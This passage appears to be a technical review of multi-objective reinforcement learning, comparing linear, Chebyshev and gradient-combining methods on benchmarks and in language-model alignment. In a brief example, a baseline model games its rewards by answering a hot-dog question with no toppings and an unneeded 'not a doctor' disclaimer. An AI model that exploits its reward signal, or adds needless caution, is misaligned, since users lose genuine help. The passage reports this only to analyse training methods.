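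They used a version of Deep Sea Treasure in which the whole front between its two ends is dented. The scalarised versions had 11 evenly spaced weightings, and the results are averages over ten trials:

| Method | Solutions found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |
| True front, as listed | 10 | 801.8 |

The dent fully explains the linear result. Only the nearest and most distant treasures are supported, and the linear version found both. These two alone give 97% of the possible hypervolume, so missing the compromises between them barely lowers that measure.

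In the benchmark's standard layout, an exact optimiser with the same 11 weightings and ideal point would find five treasures, more than the Chebyshev version found. The coarse weights therefore explain part of the shortfall, and the learning explains the rest. The algorithm ignores the time already spent, even though that time affects the Chebyshev value of the whole trip. Shah and Jeewa also observed that both scalarised versions lost solutions they had found earlier in training.

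Pareto Q-learning found the whole Pareto front. It missed only a treasure worth 24 that takes 13 steps to reach, which isn't Pareto optimal because the experiment discounted rewards by 10% per step. Discounting reduces this treasure's value to 6.78, while a treasure of 16 that takes only 9 steps is still worth 6.89.

The ranking of the two functions reversed in Four-Room, where an agent collects three kinds of shapes and the true front is unknown. With 64 weightings, the linear version reached a hypervolume of 71.4 and the Chebyshev version 49. The linear version also found more solutions (14 against 11 in the text, 12 against 9 in the table). Most weightings in both versions produced duplicates or nothing useful, so a finer grid might not have helped much. The Chebyshev version stopped finding new solutions halfway through training, while the linear version continued to find them. The most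 likely cause is unreliable value estimates, since the Bellman equation does not hold for a Chebyshev function. Pareto Q-learning needs too much memory to run on this problem.

### Local optima

*GraphAllocBench* makes it easier to tell whether a poor result comes from a hard front or a failed search, because its users can design the front and, in small problems, calculate the best possible hypervolume. An agent distributes a city's resources among competing demands. One network takes the user's preferences as input, and PPO trains it on a smooth Chebyshev function of the objectives. The table shows the share of the best possible hypervolume that this network reached, averaged over five runs, and the share for a rival method, Pareto Set Learning.

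| Front | PPO with smooth Chebyshev | Pareto Set Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, no dent | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several separate pieces | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Dented, two objectives | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Dented, five objectives | 0.30 | 0.20 |

On the disconnected front, the PPO network converged to local optima. The rival method reached 0.91 there, so the solutions PPO missed were achievable.

On the two dented fronts, none of the four methods scored above 0.30. The dents alone don't explain this, because a smooth Chebyshev function with little enough smoothing can select points inside them. These problems also have sparse rewards. For example, an objective might give no reward until the agent has produced more than five units of something. Producing three units then uses up resources without earning a reward, so the agent can't tell from small steps that a large reward is near. On the dented problem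 with two objectives, 46% of the network's solutions were worse than another of its own solutions. Results on that problem also varied widely between runs, with an average of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.21.

### Non-linear functions inside PPO

In *GraphAllocBench*, the Chebyshev function produces a single reward before PPO calculates advantages. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) tried four ways of building the non-linearity into PPO's own update instead, and all four failed.

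One attempt replaced the weighted sum of PPO's objectives, one for each reward, with a smooth maximum. With a weak non-linearity the method behaved like a weighted sum, and with a strong one training became unstable. Ambadkar and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with clipping. The clipping limits are designed for updates whose strength is proportional to the advantage, but a smooth maximum also changes the strength from batch to batch. A simpler problem may be that PPO's objective measures improvement over the previous policy rather than how well the policy scores. When advantages are normalised, the objective for every reward is zero at the start of each update, so it can't show which reward the policy is neglecting.

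Another attempt increased each advantage by the gap between a target return and the current estimated return. This gap is the same for every action in a given situation, so it doesn't indicate which action would close it. Using actual returns instead of estimates made the signal too noisy.

Another attempt used weights inversely proportional to each objective's estimated margin above a worst-case value, which corresponds to maximising the product of the margins. Noisy value estimates distorted these weights and made training unstable. If the true margin is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.1, for example, the weight doubles. Capping the weights made training steadier but removed the property that was supposed to let it reach solutions in non-convex parts of the Pareto front. The last attempt used the non-linear function only when clipping was inactive, and the updates jumped whenever clipping switched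 on or off.

Ambadkar and colleagues report no scores for these attempts, so it is hard to judge how badly each one failed. They conclude that changing PPO's objective is not the way to reach dented regions. That conclusion is too broad if it includes changing the reward, since PPO with a Chebyshev reward reached the best possible hypervolume on the smooth front in *GraphAllocBench*. Kubo and colleagues avoided the problem by using the slopes of a smooth Chebyshev function as weights for an otherwise linear update.

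Linear sums can also fail inside PPO. Suppose an action has an advantage of 1 on one objective and −0.9 on another, with equal weights, and its probability is already above the upper clipping limit. The combined advantage is positive (0.05), so PPO makes no further change. If the developer clips each objective separately before weighting them, the positive part drops out, but the negative part still contributes −0.45 and pushes the action's probability back down.

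Ambadkar and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid robot that has to run fast and save energy. The figures are averages over five runs:

| When the weights apply | Hypervolume ($10^5$) |
|---|---|
| Before clipping | 1.50 |
| Before clipping, with separate normalisation | 2.67 |
| After clipping | 3.76 |

In the first version, the network produced the same trade-off whatever the preferences. All three versions use linear weights on the same task, so a non-convex region of the Pareto front could not have caused this.

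## Comparisons on language models

Nobody can calculate the true Pareto front of a large language model, so when a new method beats a weighted sum, the sum may have had the wrong weights. To show that no linear weighting could reach a result, an experiment would need a fine sweep of weights and the right measure. If the network can represent any randomised policy, the set of achievable average scores is convex, so for any other method, some weighting has an optimum that matches or beats it on average scores. An advantage that linear weights can't match would then appear only in a per-response measure, such as the share of responses that score at least 4 on both rewards.

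The four-response example shows that average rewards can fall even when more responses score well on both rewards. A reference policy that gives each response a probability of 25% has average rewards of (5.25, 4). Training on the minimum of the two rewards with $\beta = 1$ lowers these averages to (4.41, 3.86), but raises the share of responses scoring at least 4 on both rewards from 25% to 81%. With linear weights, that share never exceeds 25% for any choice of weights or $\beta$.

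### An early test of seven functions

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) split human preferences into 12 principles, such as factuality, toxicity and sycophancy. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of responses on one principle at a time, and Williams trained a separate preference model on each set of comparisons. Williams then used PPO to train the language model on the scores, combined with one of seven functions: a weighted sum, the minimum, a soft minimum, the mean minus a multiple of the variance, the lower-third quantile, the median or the geometric mean. The weights for the sum came from a logistic regression on human preference data, so only the sum was fitted to human choices.

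Williams trained only GPT-2-medium, a very small model by current standards, to compare the functions. GPT-4-Turbo judged which of two models gave the better response to each test prompt. Every function clearly beat training on a single general preference model, but the differences between the functions were "indistinguishable from noise". The combined scores also predicted human choices about equally well. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, had trained a model to write consensus statements, using a predicted score for each person in a group. They combined the scores with functions ranging from the plain sum to the score of the worst-off person, and Williams notes that they too saw little difference in practice.

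The judge in Williams's test chose the better response overall, so the test could easily miss a difference in how balanced the responses were. Two of the functions, the soft minimum and the variance penalty, are also poor representatives of cautious training because they aren't monotonic, as Williams requires. The soft minimum averages the scores with weights proportional to $e^{-R_i/T}$, so raising a high score also shrinks that score's weight. With $T = 1$, scores of (9, 1) give 1.003 and scores of (2, 1) give 1.27, so the function ranks the second response higher even though it is worse on one reward and no better on the other.

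In the weighted sum, the regression gave the sycophancy principle a negative weight, because the responses people preferred were more sycophantic than those they rejected. An optimum under a negative weight may not be Pareto optimal, since lowering the score on that principle raises the sum. Williams points out that the developer can reset the weight to zero or above without collecting new comparisons, though this slightly reduces accuracy on the original data.

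### Curved rewards

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. They applied their Inada-inspired transformation only to the harmlessness reward, with a threshold of 0, and chose its settings by a small grid search. The baseline model was trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. They used a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, to compare the two models' responses on separate sets of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts.

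The transformed model's reported win rate on harmlessness is 75%, excluding ties, which made up 55% of the comparisons. It won about 34% of all comparisons and lost 11%. The preference rates below count each tie as half a win and also cover two simplified versions of the transformation.

| Slope below threshold | Shape above threshold | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Logarithm | 0.61 | 0.52 |
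| 1 | Logarithm | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 2 | Straight line | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The version in the last row omits the logarithm and only counts harmlessness twice as heavily below the threshold as above it, yet its average over the two columns (0.58) is slightly higher than that of the full transformation (0.565). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the extra weight on low harmlessness scores. The obvious comparison would be a linear sum with more weight on harmlessness, but the experiments used only an equally weighted sum. There is no particular reason to prefer equal weights, since the two learned reward models may be on different scales.

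The sample responses show that the baseline was exploiting its rewards. When a user asked about hot dog toppings, it suggested none, wished the user a great day and added that it was not a doctor. The transformed model suggested onions and garlic powder. This improves on the baseline, but different baseline weights might also have prevented the exploitation.

*GTAlign* (2025) tested a weighted product (a Cobb–Douglas function) of a user welfare score and a model welfare score. It compared the product with training on either score alone and with a linear combination of the two. The product gave the highest social welfare, improving it by an average of 7.2% across tasks. It also did better on hypervolume, but the comparison included only one linear combination, so we don't know how a sweep of weights would have done.

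Theory alone shows that the projection method of Xiong and Singh, at its optimum, can't reach a policy that linear weights would miss. The method averages first and includes a KL penalty, so the policy that comes closest to its target is also the only optimum of one fixed weighted sum. The method can still save the developer a search for the right weights.

### Weights that change during training

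*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, by Yining Lu and colleagues, contains both the strongest claim against fixed weights and two methods meant to replace them. In the main experiments, the model was Qwen3-8B and the task was a set of competition mathematics problems. Three rewards of 0 or 1 measured whether an answer was correct, concise and clearly laid out. The paper compared its methods with three fixed weightings:

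- 0.5 for accuracy and 0.25 for each of the others;
- equal weights;
- 0.25 for accuracy and 0.375 for each of the others.

The first method keeps the user's weights and multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest version of the model has extended the front found so far. Every response in a training step gets the same factor, so it can't change which responses score higher. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which cancels the factor. The paper's reported differences between this method and fixed weights under GRPO are therefore probably due to chance. In one case, accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850 and the average answer shrank from 701 tokens to 619, which gives an idea of how much equivalent runs can differ. With the other two algorithms, the factor acts roughly like a change in step size.

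The second method does change the weights. If $g_i$ is the gradient of objective $i$, it multiplies each weight by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta}{\mu}\; g_i \cdot \sum_k g_k\right)$$

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ limits how fast the weights move. Take the earlier gradients of (4, 1) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness, which add up to (3, 2). The products are 14 and −1, so with $\eta/\mu = 0.1$ equal weights become 0.82 and 0.18. MGDA chose 0.2 and 0.8 for the same gradients, because it looks for a direction that helps both objectives. The adaptive rule instead favours the objective whose gradient does most for the total. Its derivation starts from the aim of improving the plain sum of the objectives as fast as possible, so it isn't designed to find points that a weighted sum would miss.

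The results under GRPO are averages over the non-dominated versions of the model saved during training:

| Weights | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, more on accuracy | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, equal | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, less on accuracy | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Adaptive | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| Fixed, less on accuracy, constant learning rate | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |

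The adaptive weights did much better than the first three rows but only slightly better than the last, which uses fixed weights and comes from the paper's experiment with the first method. A different training set-up, including the learning-rate schedule, was enough to close most of the gap. With another algorithm, REINFORCE, the adaptive weights reached an accuracy of 0.802 with answers of 1,202 tokens, while fixed weights at a constant learning rate reached 0.789 with 837 tokens, so neither was better on every objective. The adaptive method took an average of 6 fewer steps, out of about 70, to reach its front than the fixed weights trained alongside it.

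### Which policies the impossibility claim needs

The paper's abstract states that fixed linear weights "provably" fail to capture non-convex fronts. This is true, but it doesn't show that a language model's front is non-convex, and the experiments don't test whether it is.

For average scores, the claim can hold only if the policies are restricted to deterministic ones, a finite list of trained models, or those of a network too limited to represent mixtures of the policies it can learn. The paper argues that the randomness of a language model's responses makes the problem worse, but randomness allows a model to fill a dent in the Pareto front.

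In the follow-up paper *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) acknowledge the convexity theorem of Lu, Herman and Yu but object that it relies on strong assumptions about randomness and numerical stability. The objection about numerical stability has some force where the Pareto front is flat, but it concerns how easily a developer can select a compromise, not whether that compromise lies in a dent in the front.

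These rewards may not conflict at the optimum. If every problem has an answer that is correct, short and clear, a policy that always gives such answers gets the maximum score on all three, and every set of positive weights has the same optimum. The trade-offs seen in training would then reflect what the model has learned so far. The original paper found limited gains for two models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy fell whenever their answers got shorter. It suggests that they may lack the capacity to improve both accuracy and brevity, or may have little room left for improvement.

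### Methods that combine gradients

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* applies MGDA to Mistral-7B, with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. MGDA pays most attention to the objective with the smallest gradient, which may be the one that least needs improvement. The new method, GAPO, therefore divides each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, before combining them. To save memory, it uses only the gradients of the network's last layer. These are the average scores on test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety-related questions:

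| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, divided by length | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, divided by squared length | 7.67 | 6.81 |

The scores in the table come from the same reward models used in training, so we can't tell from the table whether the trained model exploited their errors. In a separate check, GPT-4o also preferred GAPO's responses to the starting model's on both objectives.

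The table does not include a fixed weighted sum of rewards. The paper makes that comparison with a variant called P-GAPO, which adds the two normalised gradients using the user's weights. P-GAPO mostly did better than training on a weighted sum of rewards at helpfulness weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. Four weightings are too few to show that no weighted sum could match the better results. The paper cites Hu and colleagues on the limits of weighted sums, but in the networks they analysed, weighted sums can miss part of the Pareto front only when there are at least three tasks, and this comparison has two rewards.

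P-GAPO's weights also don't specify a trade-off in the usual way. At a compromise where neither objective can improve without hurting the other, the two gradients point in opposite directions. After both are scaled to length 1, their weighted sum has length $|2\lambda - 1|$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on helpfulness, so it is zero only at $\lambda = 0.5$. With exact gradients and any other weight, training would move past every compromise towards the best policy for the favoured objective. In practice, the final policy depends on noise, the learning rate and when the developer stops training.

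Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, avoid reward models and use DPO, with a separate training loss for each objective. Their method, RACO, starts from the weighted gradient $g_0$ and adds a correction:

$$g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G}{\|\tilde G\|},$$

where $c$ is below 1 and $\tilde G$ is a mixture of the gradients that favours whichever objective the step would otherwise neglect. In the mixture, no objective's coefficient may exceed the weight the user gave it. For the earlier gradients of (4, 1) and (−1, 1), with equal weights and $c = 0.4$, the corrected step is (0.99, 1.51), which raises both scores, as $g_0$ alone would not.

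One study trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts, with quality and brevity as the objectives. In 60% of the training pairs, people preferred the longer summary, so quality and brevity favoured different summaries. The baselines were a weighted sum of the two losses and AMoPO, each at five weightings from 0.2 to 0.8. On 2,000 held-out pairs, the study's new method had the best Pareto front for both models. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, it was the only method that also improved brevity on Llama.

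Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen and Gemma models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and GPT-5.1 compared the responses with an emphasis on harmlessness. Their method, RACO, usually won, but its win rate fell as low as 43% against one baseline. They explain that when harmlessness had a high weight, RACO gave up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness.

Five weightings make a better sweep than most, but the paper's theorem means the results can't show that the method reaches points plain training cannot. Wherever the method settles, the weighted sum of the losses, with the user's weights, has zero slope, so plain training on the same sum could in principle settle there too. The correction may still help the search find a better one of these points or get there sooner. The developer also has to tune $c$, for which Chen and colleagues used values from 0.4 to 0.8 depending on the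 model.

### Nine methods on the same tasks

Lu and Jiang compared nine existing methods, including an equally weighted sum, the adaptive weights described above, the smooth Chebyshev function and MGDA. They also proposed a tenth, COVER. Their main experiments used models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, is the most informative test here because it includes several fixed weightings. In the table, the weights are for helpfulness, following instructions and conciseness, in that order, and each result is an average over three runs.

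| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| Weights 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.954 | 0.626 | 0.923 |
| Weights 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |
| Adaptive weights | 0.718 | 0.707 | 0.899 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
| Smooth Chebyshev | 0.000 | 0.241 | 1.000 |

Raising the helpfulness weight from 0.33 to 0.45 increased helpfulness from 0.715 to 0.954. Someone who tried only equal weights might have concluded that a weighted sum couldn't produce a helpful model. The third fixed weighting nearly matched MGDA on two objectives and beat it by 0.07 on the other. The adaptive weights and COVER were within the margin of error of equal weights.

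The scores are crude proxies. The helpfulness score is the word count, capped at 150, and a response counts as concise if it is shorter than the average of all responses so far in that training run. The conciseness standard therefore tightens as responses shrink, and it differs between methods. The convexity theorems assume fixed rewards, so they don't cover a reward that changes during training.

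The smooth Chebyshev function, which in theory suits compromises best, produced one-token responses. The formula alone doesn't explain this. If the ideal score is 1 on every objective and the weights are equal, the largest shortfall is 1.0 for these responses and only 0.31 for the model trained on the equally weighted sum, so an optimiser that worked properly would have selected that model. On the mathematics problems, the same function gave one of the highest final accuracies, though its answers were three to four times as long as COVER's.

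Lu and Jiang explain why one objective can fall while the combined score rises. For a small training step of size $\eta$, the change in the average of reward $r_m$ is approximately

$$\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s),$$

where $s$ is the combined score and the covariance is over the model's current responses to a prompt, averaged across prompts. In the four-response example with equal probabilities, the variances are 9.19 for helpfulness and 9.5 for harmlessness, and their covariance is −9. Under equal weights both rewards have a small positive covariance with the sum, so both improve at first. With a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, the covariance for harmlessness is $0.4 \times 9.5 - 0.6 \times 9 = -1.6$, so harmlessness falls.

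The rule applies to one step at a time and doesn't predict where training ends. On the mathematics problems, the smallest Qwen2.5 model reached an accuracy of 0.535 when trained on accuracy alone. With all three rewards, it reached 0.359 under equal weights and 0.361 under adaptive weights, although accuracy almost never had a negative covariance with the combined score. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. By the paper's criterion, one objective got worse while another improved in 19 of 30 runs, and 18 of those were on the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, this happened only with the equally weighted sum. That is the clearest case of other methods beating it, but each of those results is from one run.

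COVER raises the weight of any objective whose covariance with the training signal falls below a target. With the highest target, the accuracy weight on the smallest Qwen2.5 model rose from 33% to 74% of the total. Final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, but conciseness fell somewhat. A fixed weight of 60% or 70% on accuracy might have done the same. The COVER paper tested fixed weights on IFEval instead, where holding the weights at COVER's averages gave more helpfulness (0.764) but less obedience to instructions (0.676) than COVER did. The paper suggests that the timing of the changes matters as well as the average weights.

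He and Maghsudi's method, PAMA, did badly in both of these papers. It reached an accuracy of about 0.36 on Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.83 for fixed weights, and failed to learn the mathematics task on the smaller models. For the first paper, PAMA was rebuilt from its published description because the code wasn't available, so the poor results may be partly due to the reconstruction.

### Functions that remain untested

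None of these experiments trains a language model on a general OWA, a Gini function or a Hurwicz criterion with weight on both the best and the worst score. Williams's test comes closest with the minimum, lower quantile and median, which are OWAs that put all or nearly all the weight on one or two ranks. Siddique and colleagues ran their Gini experiments on ordinary reinforcement learning tasks.

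Anyone testing these methods on language models would first have to decide whether to combine the scores before or after averaging across responses. In their work on adjusting policies at run time, Siddique and colleagues argue that only a welfare function of the average returns guarantees fair treatment of the objectives. Fan and colleagues instead combine before averaging. For a user who sees one response, an OWA of that response's scores is more relevant. The experiment could then measure the share of responses whose worst score is acceptable and compare it with the best share from a fine sweep of linear weights.
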